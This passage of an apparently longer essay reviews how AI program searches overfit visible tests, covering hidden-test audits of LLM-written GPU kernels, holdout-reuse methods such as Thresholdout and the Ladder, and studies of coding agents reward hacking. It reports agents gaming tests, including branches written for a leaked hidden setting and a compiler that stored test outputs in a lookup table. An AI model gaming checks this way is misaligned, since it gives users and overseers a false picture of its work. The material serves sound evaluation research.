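Both winners that gave wrong answers had passed every correctness check during the search. One of them, Gemini's kernel for a proof about table lookups, replaces slow division by a prime with multiplication by a precomputed constant. The constant for the second field was off by 5 in about 9 billion, but all visible configurations used the first field, so that line never ran during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the same code with the right constant and kept most of its gain.

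The other was Opus's kernel for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. Opus wrote a specialised version for each of the visible dimensions (8, 16 and 32) and sent all other cases to the 32-dimensional version. The hidden configuration had 24 dimensions, so the kernel processed 32 entries where the data had only 24. The covariance of its samples was about ten standard errors from the correct value, an error the visible checks did not catch.

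GPT-5.5's Fourier transform kernel has fast routines for lengths 32, 64 and 128, and falls back on a textbook direct method for all others. At the hidden length of 256, this fallback is correct but slower than the starting kernel, because it does 256 multiplications per output value where the starting kernel needs eight stages. It does about 32 times as much arithmetic per output, which reduced the speed-up from 2.95 on the visible settings to 0.23 on the hidden one.

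The three overfit winners contain no such branches. In one task, the kernel adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. The visible data spread the points evenly, and Gemini's kernel assigned one worker to each bucket. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points went to a single bucket, so most workers sat idle while one processed that bucket, and the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel also relied on an even spread, though it used a different data structure, and its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18. It still counts as a success because 1.18 is above the threshold, even though it lost nearly all of its gain.

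The scoring formula can also encourage overfitting. Opus's kernel for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, ran at 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on both of the larger visible grids. The loop accepted it because a speedup on the smallest grid, which must have been about 1.6-fold, raised the geometric mean to 1.13. Rejecting any candidate that gets slower on a visible configuration would have stopped this one without a hidden test.

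### When the task text gives away the hidden setting

Three of the 12 cryptographic task texts named the hidden configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels in those tasks contained a branch written specially for it. One text said that the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, would be "3329 or 8380417". The visible configurations used 3329, and GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each value. The hidden test therefore measured a branch prepared for it, so the similar speed-ups of 3.92 and 4.08 are not evidence that the kernel transfers to unseen settings. The 37 successes include all four of these kernels. Without them, 33 of the 53 wins have a reliable hidden result.

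To test whether the disclosure caused the branches, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original text and once with the hidden setting removed. Four of nine winners had a branch for the hidden setting with the disclosure, compared with one without it. That one branch came from general knowledge. GPT-5.5 had tuned its kernel for every hash length in a range that included the standard 32 bytes, and it kept its full speed-up.

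The effect on the hidden scores is much less clear. Seven of nine winners passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's result on the modulus task, where its hidden speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68, a slowdown, once the text no longer named the second modulus. The other two models' hidden speed-ups rose on the same task. The table gives all the hidden speed-ups for this task, including those from the main experiment, which also used the original text.

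| Model | Main experiment, setting disclosed | Repeat, setting disclosed | Repeat, setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | wrong | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Between runs under the same conditions, Opus went from a twofold speedup to a wrong answer, and Gemini from a fourfold speedup to a slowdown. With that much variation, one pair of results cannot show that the disclosure hid a failure. There is better evidence that disclosure leads models to write special branches, because these branches appear in the code of several winners and disappear when the text changes.

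### Is tuning to a known size a fault?

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that building a kernel for a known array size is legitimate and is the main reason handwritten kernels beat general libraries. In one example, GPT-5.5 fixed a loop at the task's 64 channels. The compiler could then lay out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in registers, and the kernel ran 2.2 times faster than PyTorch.

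Their hidden tests therefore keep the input sizes and change the values. Each kernel must give correct output on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. This caught a GPT-5.5 kernel for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, so the kernel could pass by returning its input unchanged, and it recorded a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues time kernels only on the original inputs, so their tests could not have found the slow 256-bit mode in the carry-less multiplication kernel.

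The disagreement is mostly about what the user asked for. A team that will only run one array size loses nothing by using a kernel built for that size. Gallego's tasks required kernels that handle any parameters they receive, so a neglected code path is a defect. An auditor should find out which requirement applies before choosing the hidden cases.

A branch on the array size does not prove a fault, even in a kernel that has to be general. *ForgeStencil* (2026) describes a search that produced many such branches in kernels for stencils, calculations that update each point of a grid from its neighbours. The average speed-up was 4.11 on the cube-shaped grids used for tuning and 4.04 on long, thin grids that the tuning had not targeted. The weakest kernel's speed-up fell from 3.42 to 2.70, which is still a large gain.

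### Six rules for designing the hidden test

Gallego draws six rules from the audit:

1. Check the task text for any mention of the hidden configuration.
2. Choose hidden cases that a model cannot list in advance.
3. Do not rely on instructions. The sumcheck text forbade building configuration values into the code as constants. The winner obeyed by reading d when it ran, and then branched on it.
4. Search the code for branches on configuration values, which is cheap and finds the explicit ones, but expect to miss faults such as the register overflow and the wrong constant.
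5. Measure speed as well as correctness on the hidden configuration.
6. Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

The fifth rule has the clearest support in the data. Only two of the 16 failures gave wrong answers, so a hidden test that checked only correctness would have passed the other 14.

The second rule takes more care to apply. Cryptographic standards use only a handful of moduli, and a kernel can easily include a branch for each. Array sizes offer far more choice. If no single value has a probability above μ of being the hidden one, a kernel with L named values recognises the hidden case with a probability of at most L·μ. With ten branches and 100,000 equally likely sizes, that is 0.01%. (The paper also proves how far feedback from the evaluator can inflate a score.)

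*Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a similar procedure based on software specification, in which the developer declares the shapes a kernel supports and the tester draws hidden shapes from them at random. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tested a checker that generates varied shapes. The checker caught all nine kernels with planted bugs and accepted all 15 correct ones. This shows that the method can work, but because the bugs were planted, it doesn't show how often real searches produce such bugs.

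Gallego recommends sizes that are not powers of two, because the models' kernels were already prepared for powers of two. The hidden grid widths 192 and 1,536 exposed two of GPT-5.5's kernels for this reason. This advice may stop working, because the scientific suite's hidden values (24, 192, 768 and 1,536) are all one and a half times a power of two, which is easy to guess. GPT-5.5's sampling kernel already had a special version for 24 dimensions, so the hidden test never reached the kernel's general code for other dimensions. Drawing the value at random after the search has finished would be safer.

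Tests at random sizes can miss a kernel that branches on a range, such as all sizes below 1,000, rather than on specific values. They also would not have exposed the assumption about evenly filled buckets, because exposing it required different data. Gallego found that the most informative hidden tests changed the distribution of the data, ran the same code in a heavier setting, or used arithmetic that the search had never executed.

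### How far the numbers can be trusted

All the results come from one chip, with one run for each pairing of task and model and at most 15 rounds in most runs. Gallego therefore presents the study as evidence that these failures occur and of how they arise, not as a ranking of the models. Gallego also repeated three Opus runs from the main experiment, and the mixed results support that caution. One run reproduced a genuine gain, the sumcheck run failed again in a different way, and the carry-less multiplication run produced no win.

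A longer search could raise the failure rate by tuning kernels further to the visible configurations, or lower it by finding more general improvements. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It also does not cover searches that keep a large population of candidates, because the loop kept only one.

Timing noise could explain the milder failures. Repeated timings of three compute-heavy starting kernels varied by less than 1%, but those of a fourth, which finishes within about a millisecond, varied by around 10%. Gallego also found that speed on a single hidden size, as a fraction of the hardware's limit, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as the chip's temperature and cache contents changed. Measuring the starting kernel and the winner in the same session removes much of this error, but a hidden speed-up of 0.94 or 0.97 from one session is still weak evidence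 of a real slowdown. The second grader dismissed two such cases as noise. Timing noise does not explain the wrong answers, and it is far too small to explain the speed-ups of 0.23 and 0.34.

A pass is also limited evidence, because each task has only one hidden configuration. The extra run takes seconds of GPU time, so a team could test each winning kernel on dozens of hidden configurations and report the slowest result along with the average.

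## How often a held-out test can be reused

In the kernel experiment, the harness ran each hidden configuration once, after the search had ended. But a team that sees a winner fail its held-out test will often change the prompt or the search settings and try again. The test then influences which candidates the search produces, and its later results become less reliable. Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which each new question depends on earlier answers from the same data.

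### Why reuse makes a test less reliable

Suppose each test case gives a score between 0 and 1, and a team wants a candidate's average on the test to be within 0.1 of its true average, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, shows that 185 randomly drawn cases are enough for one candidate. For 100 candidates chosen in advance, 415 cases are enough, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The calculation no longer holds if the team chooses its second candidate after seeing the first one's result, because that choice depends on the test cases.

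*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows with a simple attack that a held-out test can be badly overfitted even if it returns only one bit per submission. Suppose a test has n hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and learns only whether each list got at least half the labels right. The attacker discards the lists that did not and takes a majority vote of the rest on every label. Each remaining list is slightly better than chance on these particular labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, it gets about 61% right, but it would get only 50% right on fresh labels.

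An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The predictor scored over 63% on the held-out set, although the analyst had used that set only to double-check each attribute.

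### Thresholdout: hiding most of the held-out results

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called Thresholdout, which controls all access to the held-out cases. The analyst may use the training cases freely. For each candidate, the procedure works as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a small random amount.
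3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If it is above, return the held-out average plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case, so the analyst cannot tune a candidate to individual cases. This property is called differential privacy. With a chosen probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true average until the budget runs out, no matter how the analyst picks candidates. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few candidates overfit.

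On the random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good predictor. However, these runs used weaker settings than the proof requires. With the proof's exact constants, answering 100 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would take about 14 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use.

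A simpler procedure, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a fixed number of failures. It can handle almost any such question, including whether a kernel's speed-up exceeds 1.05. With m questions and at most b failures, the chance of a misleading result on any one question rises by a factor of at most m^b. For 100 questions and two failures, that factor is 10,000, so each test must already be very reliable on its own.

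### The Ladder: publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder stores each entrant's best published error rate. If a new submission's error rate is lower by more than a step η, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old rate again, so entrants learn nothing from small fluctuations.

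An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, which limits how many different sequences of feedback an entrant can see. Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove that after k submissions on n cases, the published best differs from the true best by at most an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard with precise scores, the majority-vote attack causes an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. The guarantee covers only the best result so far, not the submissions that failed to improve on it.

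The practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the current best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 public labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

An entrant who opens several accounts gets a separate Ladder for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An automated search has the same problem if each island or restart has its own record and information passes between them.

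### A bound based on the amount of feedback

Gallego applies this reasoning to a search loop that writes programs. The result is a safety margin

r = B·√( ((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ),

where

- N is the number of test cases, drawn independently from the cases the user cares about;
- B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on one case;
- k is the total feedback in bits, so that "better" or "worse" counts as one bit per round;
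- β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's true average is more than r below its measured average. This holds because a program-writer that receives k bits of feedback can produce at most 2^(k+1) different candidates across all the answers it might receive. That set exists, in principle, before anyone draws the test cases, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each member. Ten bits of feedback therefore require the same margin r as choosing about 2,000 candidates in advance.

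Gallego's example is a search of ten rounds with β = 0.05 and three test cases, as in the kernel experiment. If the harness returned one bit per round, the margin r would be about 1.33B. A margin that large guarantees nothing, because the true score cannot be more than B below the measured one. The actual harness returned three speeds per round, which at 64 bits each gives 1,920 bits over the ten rounds and a margin of 14.9B.

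The table shows how many cases would reduce the margin to 0.1B. Gallego gives the figures for feedback of one bit and of three numbers, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Total bits | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None until the search ends | 0 | 185 |
| "Better" or "worse" | 10 | 530 |
| Average score, rounded to a hundredth of the range | 67 | 2,500 |
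| Average score at full precision | 640 | 22,400 |
| Three numbers at full precision | 1,920 | 67,000 |
| One number per test case at full precision | 640 per case | no number is enough |

In the last row, every added case also adds feedback, so the margin never falls below 14.9B.

Longer searches need more cases. A thousand rounds of one-bit feedback would require about 35,000 cases. If the test stops giving feedback after ten "better" results, far fewer feedback histories are possible, and the requirement drops to about 3,100. The Ladder benefits from the same effect.

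### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

A bound like this could be far too cautious, so Gallego also constructs an attack. The attack assumes that a program can recognise which of m equally common groups a test case belongs to, and can raise or lower its score by σ on any group. The attacker pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that scores higher on one group and lower on the other, and asks whether this program beats a neutral one. The answer shows which group happens to have more cases in the test.

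After m/2 questions, the attacker combines the answers into one program that does better on the more numerous group in every pair. Its true average equals the neutral program's, because the gains and losses cancel over all possible cases. On the test, its expected average is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N), provided the test has at least four cases per group. The inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of feedback to cases. The upper bound grows at the same rate, so no analysis could improve on that rate. A computer has checked the proofs of both results, assuming two standard inequalities.

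With 48 cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, the attack needs six one-bit answers. The theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Gallego's simulation produced 14 points. The upper bound gives a 95% margin of 29 points for the same test, so it is conservative by roughly a factor of two.

The attack is weaker when a program cannot list the test values in advance. In Gallego's example with 2,048 cases, the simulated attack inflates the score by about 0.14σ if the cases take their modulus from a short public list. If the cases instead vary in array size, with about 100,000 possible sizes, programs that branch on single sizes can gain at most 0.018σ, though programs that branch on ranges of sizes can gain more.

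### Where real test suites break the assumptions

The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn independently at random, but benchmark developers usually pick them by hand. The kernel suites used three fixed configurations, which a program can recognise exactly, so only the score range B limits the inflation. Many suites also contain near-copies of the same problem, so a thousand questions built from 50 templates may provide little more evidence than 50 independent questions.

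Scores must also have a known range. Gallego's kernel score has one because it is a fraction of the hardware's limit. A raw speed-up has no known maximum, so one false 374-fold result can dominate an average. Capping each case's score fixes this, but it also ignores real gains above the cap.

Feedback is also easy to undercount, because error messages, running times and a colleague's remark that the hidden test "looked bad" all carry information. If the test cases were in the language model's training data or in the task text, the bound does not apply, because the candidates depended on the cases from the start.

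Finally, the bound protects only against overfitting. The same scoring code produces both averages, so a flaw in that code can inflate them equally.

### SIREN: separating the final choice from its evaluation

A search usually ends with several good candidates, and choosing among them is one more use of the test. SIREN, a protocol by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, deals with this last step. Its experiments concern searches for better prompts:

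1. Finish the search on one set of questions, then freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on one half, and convert the scores into weights that favour the better candidates.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

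To compute a confidence interval, SIREN randomly varies the importance of each question 2,000 times. The calculation includes each question's effect on both the weights and the final score, and does not require another search.

Simulations show the error that SIREN is meant to prevent. All candidates were equally good, and each answered 500 questions. The winner's score on the questions used to select it overstated its true performance by 1.5 percentage points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. A team with 50 candidates reported a higher score than a team with three in 94% of trials, although neither was better. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. In a similar simulation with 50 candidates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time.

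The tests on real models are harder to interpret. They covered 176 combinations of 11 language models, two subjects (mathematics and law), two search methods and four search budgets. For each pairing of subject and search method, the winner's score averaged between 1.0 and 3.1 points above a common reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. SIREN correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's score.

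However, the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which gives the best candidate only slightly more weight than the others. Two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A team that deploys the best prompt should expect to do better than that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own selection rule, the errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods gave the correct comparison with the default in 165 of 176 cases.

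With shortlists of only six or ten prompts and over 1,000 questions, there was little overfitting to correct. SIREN's advantage should therefore be larger with many similar candidates and few questions, as in the simulations. Its guarantee assumes that the search is over, so a team that resumes the search after seeing the result needs new questions.

### Less overfitting in practice than in theory

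Real leaderboards can overfit far less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams, 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test cases. The top 50 entries scored slightly worse on the public cases than on 8,400 private ones, whereas overfitting would have made the public scores better. The difference was within normal random variation. With as many submissions and test cases, a majority-vote attack could raise accuracy on yes-or-no labels from 50% to about 65%.

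Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use the test only to see whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. The teams also averaged only about nine submissions each.

This is a reasonable objection to treating every reused test as worthless, but a single contest is weak evidence, and Blum and Hardt also mention many forum posts about inflated public scores on Kaggle. An automated search is more likely to overfit than these teams because it can submit thousands of candidates, react to every small change in score and write code that recognises particular test cases, as the winning kernels did.

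### Choosing between one use, coarse feedback and fresh cases

The best choice depends on how much feedback the team needs and what new cases cost. For the ten-round search above, a fresh test set in every round would take about 265 cases per round, or 2,650 in total, and the team could look at every detail of the results. Reusing one set takes only 530 cases if the team sees just "better" or "worse", but 22,400 if it sees the exact average. The two approaches need about the same number of cases when the team sees a score rounded to two decimal places, so a team that wants more detail than that should draw fresh cases.

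A script can easily generate new array sizes and input data for kernels, so there is little reason to reuse a test. If each case needs an expert or a laboratory, the team should use the test only once, after making every other decision. Even then, three cases are too few to certify an average, because the margin is 0.78B, but one wrong answer still proves that a program is defective.

Coarse feedback suits a test with hundreds or thousands of cases that the team cannot easily replace. The team should publish only clear improvements and decide before the search starts how many it will publish. If it needs numerical scores from such a test, it can add noise to them, but on a small test, enough noise to protect the cases would also hide the differences between candidates. The team should log every look at the results, including informal ones. Once it reaches the limit, it should move the old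 cases into the visible set and draw new hidden ones.

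## Following visible and hidden scores as a search proceeds

A hidden test at the end of a search shows only whether the winner works. To find out when the search went wrong, or whether it passed over a better program, an auditor gives two scores to programs from several points in the run. The visible score is the proxy that the search selects on, and the hidden score is a better measurement that is not available to the search.

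### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve

The best-known curves of this kind come from research on reward models. Collecting human ratings at every point on a curve costs too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Best-of-n sampling then picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored the same answer.

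They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Ordinary answers have an average score of zero, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

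| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, ten samples give 83% of the largest possible gain. At 1,000 samples the gold score is only 5% below its peak, a drop that a small test could not distinguish from noise, and at 60,000 a third of the gain is gone. The proxy score does not show this decline, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

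Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, where it still fit. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores. They think the decline happens mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

Individual answers do not follow the average curve. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Two scores for one program therefore cannot establish a trend. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since it scored the answer about potholes above the right one.

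For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. Evolutionary program search has no simple formula for its KL divergence, so an auditor has to measure the curve step by step.

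### Coding agents with visible gains and no hidden ones

The company Weco AI tracked both scores during program search in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). The full study, reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), covers two kinds of task. In 43 tasks based on KernelBench, the visible score was the speed of a kernel on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used the kernel. In ten programming-contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, the visible score came from a few test instances and the hidden score from the full set. Three language models each ran for 100 steps, three times per task and setting.

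The study counted a search as reward hacking if its visible score improved on the starting program's but its hidden score did not. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the contest ones.

These figures are not rates of exploitation. If an operation takes up 2% of a training run, a kernel that honestly doubles the operation's speed shortens the run by only 1%. Timing noise can easily hide a gain that small, and the study would then count the honest kernel as a hack. On the contest problems, the counted cases usually come from overfitting to the few visible instances.

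In the kernel searches, too, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain widened, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The study suggests that the early steps found most of the real improvements and later steps increasingly selected false ones. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they do not show that hidden performance fell, because the gap would also widen if more kernels achieved a visible gain at each step while the number with a hidden gain stayed the same.

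The study then tested whether a model could detect the problem by reviewing its own search. At certain steps, the model read the history of code changes and scores and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included a warning. The table gives the share of searches that improved the visible score but not the hidden score.

| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
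|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when 10% and 20% do not, so that result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new record seems more sensible, but it had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on the contest problems. A review gives the model no new measurement, so the model has to guess from the code and the visible scores whether a gain is real. The search still rewards the visible score whatever the model concludes.

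### SpecBench: single features and combined features

SpecBench applies the same idea to much larger programs. It has 30 tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and a visible set of tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. For a program c,

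Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that c passes and s_test the share of hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues combined several coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program but keeps the version with the highest visible score. Nearly all combinations passed almost every visible test, and no strategy consistently reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores. The gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points with Claude Code under all three strategies. It was largest under Autoresearch with Codex and under AIDE with OpenCode.

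Longer searches did not close the gap either. Its typical size stayed above zero at every step, and the largest gaps often grew.

Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. According to the body, the increase is 27 points and is for the 90th percentile, so it describes the worst runs, not the average one. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on a particular project.

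The worst case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up its input in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table-based program because its visible score was higher. Anyone who had saved the earlier program and run the hidden tests on both would have seen that the earlier one was better.

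### Exploitation or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and that a program that meets the specification passes both the visible and hidden tests, as the reference programs do. But an unfinished program that doesn't exploit the tests can also pass simple tests and fail difficult ones. If most of the gap comes from such programs, it measures how much work remains and is weak evidence of exploitation.

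Much of the paper's evidence supports this objection. Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. They attribute this to optimising for single-feature tests rather than to deliberate hacking. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the hidden tests are simply harder.

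Another case fits the name even less well. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The SpecBench tests had played no part in its development, so selection on them cannot have produced the gap. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the test suite its developers used, which contained only valid programs.

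They also added combined-feature tests to the visible set. The gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. However, that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement may amount to three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

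The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates performance, whatever the cause. This helps a user decide whether to deploy the program, but someone has to read the code, as with the lookup table, to establish that the gap comes from exploitation.

Tracking the gap over time can also mislead. Suppose the visible score rises from 50% to 100% and the hidden score from 40% to 70%. The gap triples, from 10 to 30 points, even though the program is much better. In the compiler search the gap also widened, from 10 to 97 points, but the hidden score fell to zero. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a case between these two, in which a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models used in the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a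 seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search achieved nothing useful but did no real damage.

An auditor should plot the visible and hidden scores separately, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero between them. The auditor should also keep the gap's sign. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, reports the absolute difference between validation and test improvement in its main results, so that figure doesn't distinguish an agent that improved more on the hidden test data than on the validation data from one that improved less.

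### Searches that diverge less

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected complete records of 121 program searches in a dataset called EvoTrace. For the ALE-Bench problems, they took the successive best programs from each run and scored them on the private tests after the run had finished. They summarize 30 pairings of a run and a problem, across four search systems. The private score improved along with the public one in nine pairings, got worse in nine, and did not change in 12.

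Only three of the nine losses exceeded 200 rating points, the unit in which the contest organisers measure performance, and some were only one to three points. The large changes went in both directions, even on the same problem. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private score while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610, although the public score rose in both runs. A rise in the public score can therefore accompany a large gain or a large loss, but there are too few runs to show that one system is safer than the other.

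Some divergence between visible and hidden scores comes from inconsistent scoring, and better scoring removes it. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that enter machine-learning competitions. When each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score, test performance peaked early in the run and then declined, a pattern earlier researchers had attributed to overfitting. The decline disappeared when Hambardzumyan and colleagues used one fixed set of validation cases for all candidates, hid the answers and ran the scoring outside the agent's control. The agents' average leaderboard percentile, where 100 is best, rose from 72 after 24 hours to 76 after 72 hours. Without the fixed scoring, it stayed at about 56.

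To check for remaining overfitting, they compared choosing the final program by its score on cases used in the search with choosing it by its score on cases the search had never used. The results were almost the same. They conclude that the earlier decline came from lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, but warn that longer searches may still overfit.

The form of the search may matter too. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how far the submission with the best validation score fell short of the one with the best hidden test score. The gap was 6.8 percentile points with independent attempts and 1.9 with one long session, perhaps because the agent reused the same validation code throughout the session. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the lead of the submission with the best hidden score is also partly due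 to luck.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, tests agents that a search had itself improved. Their system, AIDE², rewrote the code of a research agent over eight days. Each version saw only public scores while it worked on its tasks, and the system kept a version if its average private score was the best so far. Srikanth and colleagues then gave three versions a set of kernel tasks that had not been used in the selection. They counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but either crashed in a real training run or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

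The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for a middle version and 32% for the final version. An agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%. The rate fell even though nobody had selected for a lower one, so more optimisation does not always mean more hacking. Selecting on private scores may have favoured cautious agents, but the experiment cannot show which rewrites lowered the rate.

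The rates come from 38 pairings of a kernel and a training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from 21 hacks to 12. The advantage over the human-built agent is three pairings, too few to count as a difference. A kernel can count as a hack only if it has a visible speed-up, so a fair comparison also needs the number of kernels with one. Weco AI's earlier study used a different definition, so the 55% does not show an improvement on that study's 73.8%.

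### Rescoring outside the loop

All this tracking depends on keeping the hidden scores away from the search, since a hidden test becomes less reliable once its results influence later candidates. A workable procedure has four steps:

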